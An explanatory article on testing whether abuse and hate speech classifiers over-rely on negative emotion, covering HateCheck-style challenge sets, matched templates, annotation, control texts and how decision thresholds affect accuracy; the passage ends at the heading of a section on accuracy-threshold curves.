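# Testing whether a text classifier over-relies on a concept: challenge sets and threshold sweeps

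## What it means for a classifier to over-rely on a concept

A text classifier is a program that assigns texts to categories. Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, and social scientists use them to estimate how common abuse is. Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of texts that people have labelled. If some feature accompanies abuse often enough in those examples, the classifier may learn to label a text "abusive" because of that feature alone, a fault usually called over-reliance.

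A classifier that over-relies on disgust labels both "Immigrants are disgusting" and "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting" as abusive. The first sentence is hate speech and the second is a reply to it. They share a target and an expression of disgust, so only the surrounding words distinguish them. A platform that acts on the classifier's output removes the reply along with the insult. Both sentences follow templates from HateCheck, a suite of tests for hate speech detectors (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020).

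A concept is a human-defined idea, such as disgust, that a text can express and that a person can specify with a set of examples. Most of what follows uses the broader concept of negative emotion, which Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) chose for their tests of abuse classifiers in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*.

### From text to score to label

A neural classifier first converts a text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. A final layer reduces the list to a single number and rescales it to a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher estimated probability of the positive label (here, abusive). *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır et al., 2022) gives an example from a publicly available toxicity classifier. "I saw these people." scored 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raised the score to 0.56, while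 adding "They are wonderful." instead left it at 0.01.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which a text receives the positive label. With the same score, the comment about terrible people counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6. Whoever deploys the classifier usually chooses the threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how commercial moderation services return scores and leave website operators to decide what to do with them. Even researchers use different thresholds for the same score. Röttger and colleagues set the threshold for the "identity attack" score of Perspective, a widely used service from Google's Jigsaw unit, at 0.5, while Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, set it at 0.7.

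Jigsaw is now retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to large language models for moderation. At least some of these systems still use scores and thresholds. Google's ShieldGemma, for instance, takes a text and a written policy and outputs the probability that the text violates the policy. Chance and Chang again had to choose a threshold, and used 0.5.

Once every text has a label, an evaluator can compare the labels with the right ones. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly. The true positive rate is the share of abusive texts that it labels abusive, and the false positive rate is the share of non-abusive texts that it labels abusive. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds,

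accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

Accuracy can hide very different error rates. In 2024 tests by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's moderation service caught 98.2% of the toxic comments in a collection from news websites but also flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 69.9%. On a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective caught only 24.6% of the hateful texts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 61.6%. The figures can't be used to rank the two services because the collections differ, but they show why accuracy should be reported with both error rates. Over-reliance on a concept raises the false positive rate among texts that contain the concept, which may be a small part of any general collection.

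### Necessary and sufficient, globally

*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) explains the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" with the example of a program that diagnoses flu. Fever is necessary for the diagnosis if every patient the program classifies as having flu has a fever. It is sufficient if the program classifies every patient with a fever as having flu. For texts, let C be the set of all texts that contain a concept and T the set of all texts that have a label. The concept is globally necessary for the label if T is a subset of C, and globally sufficient if C is a subset of T. "Global" means that the statement covers every text.

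Negative emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for abuse. A joke that relies on a stereotype can be abusive without using any words of negative emotion, while "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" contains one but is not abusive. The table shows the four combinations, with examples from the two papers by Nejadgholi's team and from HateCheck.

| | Abusive | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|
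| Negative emotion present | "Immigrants are disgusting." | "Muslims are grieving." |
| Negative emotion absent | "You are so smart for a woman." | "I saw these people." |

If negative emotion were sufficient for abuse, the upper right cell would be empty. If it were necessary, the lower left cell would be.

Some sentences can't be labelled correctly without more information. "They are terrible" is toxic if "they" refers to immigrants and harmless if it refers to computers. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues observe that if it refers to singers, the label depends on the definition of toxicity in use.

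Negative emotion makes a good test case because it is real evidence of abuse. In "I know these people. They are disgusting", replacing the last word with a kinder one may remove the abuse. For this reason, designers of earlier abuse detectors included negative emotion among the input features they chose by hand. A classifier that ignored it would do worse, so over-reliance means giving it too much weight, and a test has to measure how much.

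That calls for a definition of sufficiency that allows degrees. Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, note that the logical definitions suggest probabilistic ones, in which P(y | x), the probability of y given x, measures how sufficient x is for y, and P(x | y) measures how necessary it is. For an abuse classifier, what matters is how many of the texts containing negative emotion are abusive and how many of them the classifier labels abusive. In the pure form of false global sufficiency, the classifier gives the positive label to every text that contains the concept, whatever the context, even though some of those texts don't belong to the positive class. Nejadgholi and colleagues think it very unlikely that any single concept is sufficient for a label in real use. If they are right, almost any concept that a classifier treats as sufficient is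 a case of false global sufficiency, and classifiers differ mainly in how close they come to the pure form.

### Sufficiency for a single prediction

Most earlier work on explaining classifiers applied necessity and sufficiency locally, to one prediction about one text. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) start from a sentence the classifier has labelled hateful, such as "I hate women", and pick a word to examine, such as "women". To estimate the word's necessity, they have a language model replace it (sometimes together with other words) and count how often the label changes. To estimate its sufficiency, they keep the word, replace other parts of the sentence, and count how often the label stays the same.

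For an ideal classifier, the word "women" should be fairly necessary for labeling "I hate women" as hate speech, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. The word should have low sufficiency, because most sentences that mention women are not hateful.

Local scores can indicate a general fault. Balkır and colleagues found that different scores for identity terms were associated with different kinds of false positive. But a local score describes a classifier's behaviour only around one sentence, and someone choosing between classifiers wants to know how each behaves across all the texts that contain the concept. According to Nejadgholi and colleagues, averaging local scores over many sentences requires so many altered texts that it is impractical on a large scale.

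### Why the term is not "spurious correlation"

Many researchers would call the behaviour above a spurious correlation. Eisenstein (2022) remarks in *Informativeness and Invariance* that authors often use this term without defining it formally, and that the intuition is that some features are useful in the training data but unreliable in general.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that the term "spurious feature" covers two situations that call for different treatment. In the first, the feature is irrelevant to the right answer. For example, film reviews that mention Spielberg may tend to be positive in the training data, but the name has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, so a good classifier should give the same answer if another director's name replaces it. The second can arise when a classifier judges whether one sentence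 contradicts another. The word "not" doesn't settle the question by itself, but removing it often changes the right answer, so even a human reader has to rely on it.

Negative emotion is relevant to the label, so it resembles "not" far more than "Spielberg". Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid the term "spurious correlation" because it typically implies an irrelevant feature that became associated with the label through some third factor. "False global sufficiency" describes a feature that is relevant and important but not enough to determine the label on its own. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so by their definition negative emotion is spurious too.

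The right test depends on whether the feature is relevant to the label. If it is irrelevant, the tester can replace it and check that the prediction doesn't change. That check would penalise a classifier for handling negative emotion correctly, because "They are disgusting" and "They are delightful" should get different scores. For negative emotion, the tester has to keep the concept and change the text around it.

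### How training produces the fault and ordinary testing misses it

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. Suppose 100 of those examples express negative emotion about a group, and 95 of them are abusive. Raising the abuse score whenever this concept appears improves the result on 95 texts and worsens it on five. Learning which contexts make the five harmless is much harder and would improve the result on only those five. Because the concept is over-represented in the abusive class, training does little to make the classifier take context into account.

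Skews of roughly this size exist in real data. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups in HateXplain, a standard hate speech dataset, were labelled "hate speech". The concept here is the mention of a group rather than negative emotion, but a classifier could learn to over-rely on it in the same way. The developers of the toxicity classifier in *Towards Procedural Fairness* likewise attributed its high sensitivity to profanity to the over-representation of swear words in its training data.

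A skewed dataset may not be the only cause. Joshi and colleagues point out that a classifier can also fail to learn how a feature combines with its context, as when it mishandles double negation. Balancing the training data would not necessarily fix this.

The standard way to evaluate a classifier is to set aside part of the labelled data before training and measure accuracy on it. These held-out texts come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same skew. On the HateXplain sentences that mention a group, a rule that labelled everything as hate would be right 85% of the time. When few texts contain the concept, over-relying on it may lower overall accuracy only slightly. If 50 of 1,000 held-out comments express negative emotion about a group, and 45 of those are abusive, a classifier that labels all 50 abusive and makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of 99.5%, although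 it is wrong about every harmless comment that contains the concept. Röttger and colleagues built their suite partly because a detector can do deceptively well on held-out data by following simple rules.

Averages can hide other systematic faults too, even on a purpose-built test suite. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four current language models on HateCheck. Each had a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful texts) above 0.95, but one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identically worded statements about other groups.

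### Who bears the errors

Many of the harmless texts most likely to contain negative emotion about a group come from members of that group describing how others treat them. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that over-reliance can discriminate against marginalised people by misclassifying such texts. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) cites reports that Facebook and Nextdoor removed Black users' posts about their own experiences of racism. Those reports cover both automatic filters and moderation more generally, so they do not show how many of the posts were removed by a classifier.

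Classifiers can also wrongly flag counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hateful speech in order to oppose it and tends to repeat the words it objects to. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 harmful statements with replies to them and found that the longest string of words common to both averaged 3.44 words. The false positive rate on replies to hate speech, which they treat as a censorship rate, was 20% with Perspective's toxicity score and about 9% with GPT-4, the best model they tested. An NGO employee told Röttger and colleagues that people quote someone to call them out, "but that will get picked up by the system".

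Classifiers can also over-rely on slurs, much as they can on negative emotion, which causes problems for speakers who reclaim a slur. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts and found that none reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned. All did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

A test for over-reliance uses texts that all contain the concept, half of which should be labeled "abusive" and half "not abusive". A classifier that uses context will score the abusive texts clearly higher than the others, while one that relies on the concept alone will give them all similar scores.

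## Building a challenge set in which the concept appears under both labels

Researchers call such a collection a challenge set, meaning a labelled test set that probes one suspected weakness. It works only if a classifier has to use the context to tell the abusive half from the harmless half. Any other difference between the halves, such as a word that appears in only one, lets a classifier pass without doing so. Most of the work in the following procedure is removing such differences.

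1. State the concept exactly, including who holds the emotion.
2. Fix the definition of the label, and check that the classifier's training data used the same one.
3. Write or collect equal numbers of positive and negative texts that all contain the concept.
4. Have several people label the texts independently, and drop the texts they disagree about.
5. Add control texts that do not contain the concept.
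6. Keep the whole set out of the classifier's training data.

HateCheck is the best-documented example of writing and checking a challenge set. Nejadgholi and colleagues took one of their two challenge sets from HateCheck and wrote the other themselves.

### Stating the concept

"Negative emotion about a group" can mean at least three things. The writer may describe the group with a negative word, the group may feel the emotion, or the writer may feel it. Each can occur in both abusive and harmless texts. In the table, the abusive example in the middle row and the harmless one in the last row are invented. The others come from the set that Nejadgholi's team wrote and from HateCheck, whose cases are available on Hugging Face.

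| Concept | Abusive | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| The writer describes a group with a negative word | "Immigrants are disgusting." | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." |
| The group feels a negative emotion | "Immigrants are infuriated? Good. Let them suffer." | "Teachers were infuriated by the injustice." |
| The writer feels a negative emotion | "Women like you make me furious." | "It makes me furious that women earn less." |

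The distinction matters because the concepts probably differ in how often they accompany abuse. Calling a group disgusting is usually an insult, while calling it infuriated is often just reporting a fact. If the abusive half of a set contains mostly descriptions and the harmless half mostly feelings, a classifier can separate the halves by the kind of emotion. For their HateCheck set, Nejadgholi and colleagues define the concept as describing a protected group with negative emotion words. They leave the writer's own expressed emotion for future work.

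A builder also needs words that express the concept. Nejadgholi's team used the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon, which lists English words under emotions such as disgust, anger, sadness and fear and rates their intensity from 0 to 1. For the broad concept, they took the disgust and anger words, kept only adjectives, past-tense verbs and past participles, and dropped every word with an intensity below 0.5. They put the remaining words, fewer than 400, into short unlabelled sentences of the form "[group] are [word]" to test the classifiers' internal representations. They filtered the lexicon in a similar way for each of the four emotions, and each sentence in their challenge set contains a word from the relevant list.

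A lexicon like this makes the choice of words less arbitrary, but it does not separate words that name a feeling from words that describe something that provokes one. For example, it links both "scary" and "threatened" to fear, although a scary person frightens others and a threatened person is in danger. The builder still has to sort the words by hand, according to who feels the emotion.

### Matching the label to the classifier

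Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Their protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation. Under this definition, "Butchers are disgusting" is not hateful because butchers are not a protected group, and "You are disgusting" is not hateful because it mentions no group. In the copy of HateCheck on Hugging Face, both sentences are labeled "non-hateful", as are death threats against individuals.

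A toxicity classifier should flag these sentences. If an evaluator scored it against HateCheck's labels, however, each flag would count as a false positive on a text full of negative emotion, and the classifier would appear to over-rely on that concept. The three classifiers in the 2023 study detect toxicity or offensive language, which are broader categories than hate speech. Nejadgholi's team treated the groups in their own challenge set as unprotected, so they labelled its texts "abusive" or "non-abusive" instead of "hateful" or "non-hateful". They counted "All doctors are abhorrent" as abusive, though it would be non-hateful under HateCheck's definition.

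The harmful label should be defined before the texts are chosen, since the definition determines which texts can go in the harmless half. An insult to a profession can serve as a harmless example for a hate speech detector but not for a toxicity classifier. A complaint about an object, such as HateCheck's "Landfill sites are disgusting", is harmless under either definition. But it doesn't describe a group of people, so it belongs in the set only if the concept being tested is negative emotion in general.

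### How HateCheck's authors wrote and checked their cases

Röttger and colleagues started from a list of 59 "functionalities", or kinds of text that a detector should classify correctly. They drew the list from error analyses and taxonomies in earlier research, and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that work on online hate. Most of the interviewees had no technical background, but they had dealt with moderation systems for years and most had been targets of online hate. The problem interviewees mentioned most often was the misclassification of counter-speech.

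The team then cut the list to 29. They dropped anything that required images, other languages or knowledge of the surrounding conversation, and anything without broad agreement on the right label. They excluded humour for lack of agreement, since one interviewee called it "a value judgment thing". This makes the labels in HateCheck very reliable, but the suite is of little use for testing borderline cases, which may be the hardest to moderate.

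HateCheck has 29 tests, of which 18 consist of hateful texts and 11 of harmless texts that resemble them. The authors made harmless cases by changing hateful ones as little as possible, so "I hate immigrants" became "I love immigrants". When fewer words differ, a difference in score has fewer possible explanations. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateCheck*, harmless cases carry the ID number of the hateful case they contrast with, where there is one, so users can look up the pairs.

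To produce many texts, the team wrote 460 templates with a slot for a group or a slur, such as "[group] are disgusting". The groups were women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The templates yielded 3,495 cases, and the team wrote another 406 individually, for a total of 3,901. Because each group appears in the same sentences, harder sentences cannot explain why a classifier does worse on one group. However, the method makes the text less natural. Cases average about nine words, and filling the slots mechanically produced a few errors such as "Muslims's nature".

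Ten trained annotators then labelled the cases, with five for every case, which comes to about 19,500 judgements. They worked for two weeks, the first of which went to training and a trial run of 100 cases with individual feedback. The authors measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of annotator pairs that agree on a case, averaged over all cases, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. HateCheck's kappa was 0.93. About 68% of the cases are hateful, so chance agreement would be about 0.57, and a kappa of 0.93 implies that two annotators agreed about 97% of the time.

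Fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label on 22 cases. The team removed these and every other case from the same templates, 173 in all, leaving 3,728. Removing only the 22 would have left some groups with fewer cases than others.

An Arabic version of the suite on Hugging Face shows why it's worth checking labels even when they look obvious. It records three annotators' votes on each case. In a run of 58 harmless counter-speech cases, at least one annotator voted "hateful" on 40, and a majority did on four. One template is a complaint about bigots who demand the execution of people like the speaker. All three annotators called the version about black people hateful, but only one did for each of the other six groups. Some of these votes look careless, since one annotator also marked the Arabic for "I really can't stand cauliflower" as hateful. Whatever the reason,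 an evaluator who relied on the intended labels without checking the votes would miss these disagreements.

Agreement also depends on who labels the examples. Seven of HateCheck's ten annotators were white and six were British, although eight had been targets of online abuse. For reclaimed slurs, HateCheck separately asked people from the relevant communities whether the examples were realistic. A set about how people describe discrimination against their own group would benefit from the same check.

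### Controls without the concept

A classifier can fail a challenge set for reasons unrelated to the concept. For instance, if it treats any mention of immigrants as abusive, it will flag both "Immigrants are disgusting" and the sentence that objects to it, just as a classifier that over-relied on negative emotion would. One of the detectors that Röttger's team tested had a similar problem, labelling about four in five neutral statements about a group as hateful.

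Harmless control texts without emotion words, such as HateCheck's "We are a group of [group]", help show whether the concept or the group name causes false positives. If a classifier labels these controls correctly but flags harmless texts with negative emotion, the concept is the likely cause. If it flags both, the group name may be enough to trigger it. Abusive controls without emotion words, such as HateCheck's "[group] belong in a zoo", test whether the classifier can recognise abuse when the concept is missing. If it can't, negative emotion may be necessary as well as sufficient for it to flag a text.

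The controls work best when they mention the same groups and use the same sentence patterns as the main set. For example, "You have to stop calling immigrants 'newcomers'" keeps everything in the original except the disgust. Controls also need their own accuracy figure, because averaging them with the main set would hide the result that matters, as an ordinary test set does. Neither set in the 2023 study includes controls, because the study's definition of a challenge set requires every text to contain the concept.

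### The two sets in the 2023 study

Nejadgholi and colleagues built their first set from two HateCheck tests, F2 and F21. F2 contains hateful statements that describe a group in very negative terms, and F21 contains denunciations that refer to hate without quoting it directly. They took 140 cases from each, so the set is balanced, and the labels had already been validated for HateCheck.

The two halves match less closely than "Immigrants are disgusting" and "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting" suggest. In the copy of HateCheck on Hugging Face, 35 of F2's 140 cases call a group stupid, dumb or brainless, and 14 more call it a threat or a danger. These cases are hateful, but it is debatable whether they express negative emotion. F21 is more mixed than F2, because HateCheck uses it as a contrast to several kinds of hate, not just F2. Of its 141 cases, 36 object to slurs, 21 object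 to threats of murder or rape or calls for a group's death, and 21 contain other swear words. Three templates, which produce 21 cases, object to the describing words "disgusting", "pathetic" or "stupid", which F2 also uses.

As a result, a poor score on this set is hard to interpret. A classifier that reacts strongly to slurs will give high scores to the 36 harmless cases that mention them, which will look like over-reliance on negative emotion. The set's labels may also differ from those the classifier was trained on. HateCheck labels texts by whether they are hateful, and a sentence that repeats a slur to object to it is not. Someone labelling texts as offensive might reasonably flag that sentence, and a classifier trained on such labels would have learned to do the same. To test for negative emotion alone, a builder could keep only the F21 cases whose counterpart is in F2. The resulting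 set would be much cleaner but also much smaller, and it would need new templates to reach a useful size.

For the second set, the team wrote five abusive and five non-abusive templates for each of disgust, anger, sadness and fear. They filled each template with eight groups: Canadians, Chinese people, doctors, teachers, school children, football players, "my neighbours" and men. This produced 40 abusive and 40 non-abusive texts per emotion, or 320 in total. They left out the protected groups in HateCheck to separate negative emotion from hate speech. The separation is imperfect because HateCheck's definition also protects people based on national origin and sex. The team acknowledges that some people would consider nationality a protected characteristic.

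The set contains less evidence than its number of texts suggests. Eight versions of a sentence that differ only in the name of a group will often get similar scores. If a classifier handles one template badly, it may well get all eight versions wrong and lose ten percentage points of accuracy on that emotion. For many purposes, the set is therefore closer to ten texts per emotion than to 80, and adding templates would help more than adding groups.

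### When the word gives away the label

In their paper, Nejadgholi's team give one abusive and one non-abusive example for each emotion in the second set, and they keep the full list in an online repository. These are the emotion words in the paper's examples:

| Emotion | Word in the abusive example | Word in the non-abusive example |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | trash | vindictive |
| Anger | abhorrent | infuriated |
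| Sadness | pathetic | crushed |
| Fear | scary | threatened |

The words in the abusive examples disparage the group. Those in the non-abusive examples mostly describe what the group feels or suffers, although "vindictive" can be an insult too. A program could therefore label all eight examples correctly by flagging only "trash", "abhorrent", "pathetic" and "scary". The same program would wrongly flag "It's cruel to call doctors pathetic", because it relies entirely on disparaging words. The test ought to catch this fault, but these eight examples would not reveal it.

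The problem of who holds the emotion recurs here. The abusive examples describe a group and the harmless ones report its feelings, so they contain two concepts, each under only one label. A real classifier might still pass by reading the context, since phrases such as "by the injustice" do signal a harmless sentence, but these examples can't show whether it did that or only told the two concepts apart. If the rest of the set follows the same pattern, the flaw would tend to make classifiers look better than they are, so it would weaken a good result more than a bad one.

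The repair is to use every word equally often under both labels. F2 and F21 already do this for "disgusting". The same can be done for a word that disparages and for a word that names a feeling:

| Word | Abusive | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| pathetic | "Immigrants are pathetic." | "It's cruel to call immigrants pathetic." |
| infuriated | "Immigrants are infuriated? Good. Let them suffer." | "Immigrants were infuriated by the injustice." |

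A program that uses only the emotion word can't do better than chance on pairs like these. Suppose it gives each text a score g(w), where w is the text's emotion word. Both texts in a pair contain w, so they get the same score. At any decision threshold t, the program labels both texts abusive if g(w) ≥ t and neither abusive otherwise. Either way, it is right about exactly one of the two, so its accuracy is 50% at every threshold. Both texts in a pair also mention the same group, so the same argument applies to a program that uses the word and the group together.

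Even when the emotion words are matched across labels, other clues can reveal the label. If "it's cruel to call" and "stop calling" appear only in harmless texts, a classifier can pass by recognising a few common phrases of objection. Some abusive texts should therefore contain similar phrases, as in "Stop telling me immigrants aren't disgusting. They are." Length can also reveal the label, because a denunciation is usually longer than an insult. One check is to train a classifier that only counts words on half of the templates and test it on the other half. If it does much better than 50%, the builder should find out which words it is using.

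### Templates, real posts and machine-written cases

Templates make this kind of matching easy and let HateCheck compare groups exactly. But templated posts don't read like real ones, which are often longer, contain slang and refer to things a reader has to know about. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding language specific to particular platforms and communities.

Nejadgholi and colleagues call their own sets simple and recommend building future ones from real users' texts, annotated for both the concept and the label. Annotating these texts would be harder than annotating HateCheck was. Röttger's team point to an earlier test set, drawn from social media, in which annotators disagreed substantially about the labels. Builders also cannot control which words appear under which label in real posts. Finding a harmless post that calls a group "abhorrent" may take a long search, and the harmless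 posts they find may differ from the abusive ones in topic, length and tone. They could look for such posts in the collection of replies to hate speech that Gligorić and colleagues used.

Language models can write cases that are more varied than templates and cheaper to obtain than annotated posts. GPT-HateCheck, from 2024, used this approach to build a suite modelled on HateCheck. However, a prompt determines only a text's intended label. A model asked for an abusive sentence may refuse or write something too mild to count, and one asked for counter-speech may leave out the offensive word it was supposed to include. Annotators therefore need to check both the label and the presence of the concept, which offsets part of the saving. It also seems wise not to test a classifier on texts written by the language model it is built on, because they may be unusually easy for it to classify.

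Matched templates are probably the best starting point for testing over-reliance on one concept, because the comparison depends on controlling the words. A smaller collection of real posts can then show whether the result holds for the texts the classifier will process in use. If the results differ, the real posts should count for more in deciding whether to deploy the classifier, though the templates are more useful for finding out what went wrong.

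### Training on the test

A developer whose classifier fails such a test may want to add the test cases to its training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, tested the effect of doing this. They trained versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on labelled tweets and then on half of the HateCheck cases. In separate runs, they left out of this second training set one of the 29 functionalities, one of the seven groups, or one of the 11 classes into which the functionalities fall, such as counter-speech or negation.

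Accuracy rose sharply on new cases of the kinds that the models had trained on. It also rose for functionalities and groups left out of training, and more for groups than for functionalities, which makes sense because every group shares the same templates. When a whole class was left out, there was no improvement. The models had learned to pass tests closely related to those they had seen, but they became significantly worse at classifying ordinary tweets, the task that the tests were supposed to represent.

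Training on a challenge set can create a new case of over-reliance if a feature appears under only one label. HateCheck includes texts with spaces between letters because people use them to evade filters, and all of those texts are hateful. Before training on HateCheck, a model gave the correct label, non-hateful, a probability of 98% for a tweet that asked for a scholarship and had spaces between the letters in its first part. After training, that probability was 1%. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that the model had learned to associate odd spelling with hate. Training also improved some predictions. For a hateful tweet about men, the probability of the correct label rose from 21% to 98%, even though men are not among HateCheck's groups.

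Röttger and colleagues suggest training on more cases like the ones a model got wrong, but warn that this may introduce other biases. A developer who does this needs a new test, preferably with different kinds of text. F20 (denunciations that quote hate) and F21 belong to the same class, so improvement on F21 after training on F20 would be weak evidence that the model had improved on, for example, people's accounts of discrimination at work. HateCheck has also been available online for years, so a language model trained on web text may have seen its cases and their labels. Newly written texts are safer for testing recent models.

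A classifier can pass the test and still be unsound, even if it has never seen the test cases. Röttger's team say that HateCheck has "negative predictive power", a term from earlier work on test sets, meaning that failing a test reveals a weakness but passing it shows only that the weakness did not appear in those texts. A classifier might get every case in F21 right because it recognises explicit denunciations, and still flag a woman's statement that her manager called her pathetic. Nejadgholi and colleagues likewise say that their own metrics cannot show that a model is free of flaws.

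## Measuring accuracy at every decision threshold

A classifier's accuracy on a challenge set depends on the decision threshold, so accuracy at one threshold may not predict accuracy at another. The original HateCheck tests, from 2020 and 2021, used a single threshold per system. Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, Two Hat's commercial service SiftNinja, and two BERT models that they had trained on different collections of tweets. They set Perspective's threshold at 50%. SiftNinja returned a grade (no hate, mild, bad or severe) instead of a score, and they counted every grade except "no hate" as hateful.

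The table gives the percentage of texts that each system labelled correctly in F2 and F21, the two tests that make up the first challenge set described above. The last column is the mean of the two, which is the accuracy on a balanced set.

| System | Hateful descriptions (F2) | Denunciations (F21) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first tweet collection | 88.6 | 29.1 | 59 |
| BERT, second tweet collection | 84.3 | 29.8 | 57 |
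| Perspective | 95.7 | 18.4 | 57 |
| SiftNinja | 0.0 | 79.4 | 40 |

SiftNinja's averages are worse than Perspective's, but they don't show that the two systems failed in opposite ways. Perspective flagged almost everything, including 82% of the denunciations. SiftNinja flagged 21% of the denunciations and none of the hateful descriptions.

No other threshold could have raised SiftNinja's accuracy above 50%. The team had already used the available threshold that flags text most readily, and SiftNinja still labeled every hateful description "no hate". A stricter threshold would have correctly labeled more denunciations as "no hate", but it would not have caught any hate. The system seems to have reacted mainly to slurs. It caught half of HateCheck's hateful cases that contain a slur, and less than a quarter of the cases in any other hateful test. Its low accuracy is therefore not a sign of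 over-reliance on negative emotion.

An evaluator can't tell from the published percentages for Perspective whether any threshold would have separated the hateful descriptions from the denunciations well. A threshold of 0.8 would have done so if most of the hateful descriptions scored around 0.9 and most of the denunciations around 0.6, but no threshold would have if both kinds scored around 0.9. The evaluator has to look at the scores themselves to find out.

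### Why thresholds differ between uses

Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer texts. Recall (the true positive rate) then falls or stays the same, while precision (the share of flagged texts that are abusive) usually rises. If a platform removes posts automatically, every false positive silences someone, so the platform has reason to prefer high precision and a high threshold. A system that collects posts for human review can use a lower threshold, because reviewers can dismiss false positives but never see abusive posts that the system missed. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore argue that a reliable classifier should do well over a broad range of thresholds.

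Deployed systems differ in this way. Wikipedia's Automoderator undoes damaging edits without human approval. Administrators can choose a threshold that reflects "my community's comfort level with false positives", according to its specification on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers plan their work. The default is 1, and the software treats any value below 0.95 as 0.95.

Talk, an older comment system, used a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's score, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scored above the threshold, Talk warned the commenter and let them rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, Talk hid it until a moderator had reviewed it. A false positive therefore delayed a comment rather than blocking it, though the delay may matter nearly as much to someone replying to an insult in a fast-moving thread.

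Operators also change thresholds while a classifier is in use. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers remove hate speech, bullying, incitement and graphic violence, for posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. This removed more posts than the earlier thresholds would have, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes it as a more aggressive use of the automated tools. Testing the hate speech classifier only at its old threshold would not have shown how it treated denunciations of hate at the new one.

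### Why tuning needs labelled data from the place of use

If a classifier gives similar scores to the abusive and harmless texts in a challenge set, a carefully chosen threshold may still separate them. Nejadgholi and colleagues accept this, but point out that choosing the threshold requires a labelled dataset, which can be very costly. The labelled texts also have to come from the setting where the classifier will be used.

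One reason is that the share of abusive texts varies. Suppose that at a certain threshold, a classifier catches 90% of abusive texts and flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 900 abusive texts and 50 harmless ones, for a precision of 95%. On a forum where 100 of 10,000 comments are abusive, it flags 90 abusive comments and 495 harmless ones, and precision drops to 15%. The harmless comments may also differ. A support group for people who have faced discrimination will contain far more negative emotion than a cookery forum, so a classifier that over-relies on negative emotion will have a higher false positive rate there at the same threshold.

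Many users of Perspective seem to have skipped this work. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. It reports that the available guidance on thresholds came from particular datasets and tasks, and that in practice researchers chose a threshold study by study without documenting the choice. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, did more than many. It took a threshold of 0.7 from Perspective's documentation and then checked it on its own material, where GPT-4o judged 86% of the key segments above 0.7 to be toxic. This check can't show how many toxic segments scored below 0.7.

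People also disagree about what a toxicity score means. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, interprets a score of 0.7 as a prediction that seven in ten human moderators would call the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this kind of reading. They argue that, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, a score reflects neither agreement among annotators nor how common toxicity is. If they are right, new users can't know what a threshold of 0.7 means for their own data without testing it there.

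Even a well-tuned threshold can go out of date. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update, and when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Websites that still use the service will soon have to tune a replacement, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with migration. Meta may have to do similar work. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes experiments with more advanced AI systems in enforcement, and a new model's scores may not match the old model's.

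Some operators do collect the right data. The documentation of Moderation API, a commercial service, recommends that customers wait until their own moderators have reviewed a few hundred posts, then compare the scores of those they allowed with the scores of those they rejected. Wikimedia's developers start with a target, such as catching 90% of damaging edits, and look up the threshold that meets it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* describes this as something all users of the models want to do. For Meta's *precision metric*, people label samples of the content Meta has acted on and estimate how much of it broke the rules. This covers only false positives, and they would also have to label posts that Meta left alone to estimate misses.

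### Drawing the accuracy-threshold curve

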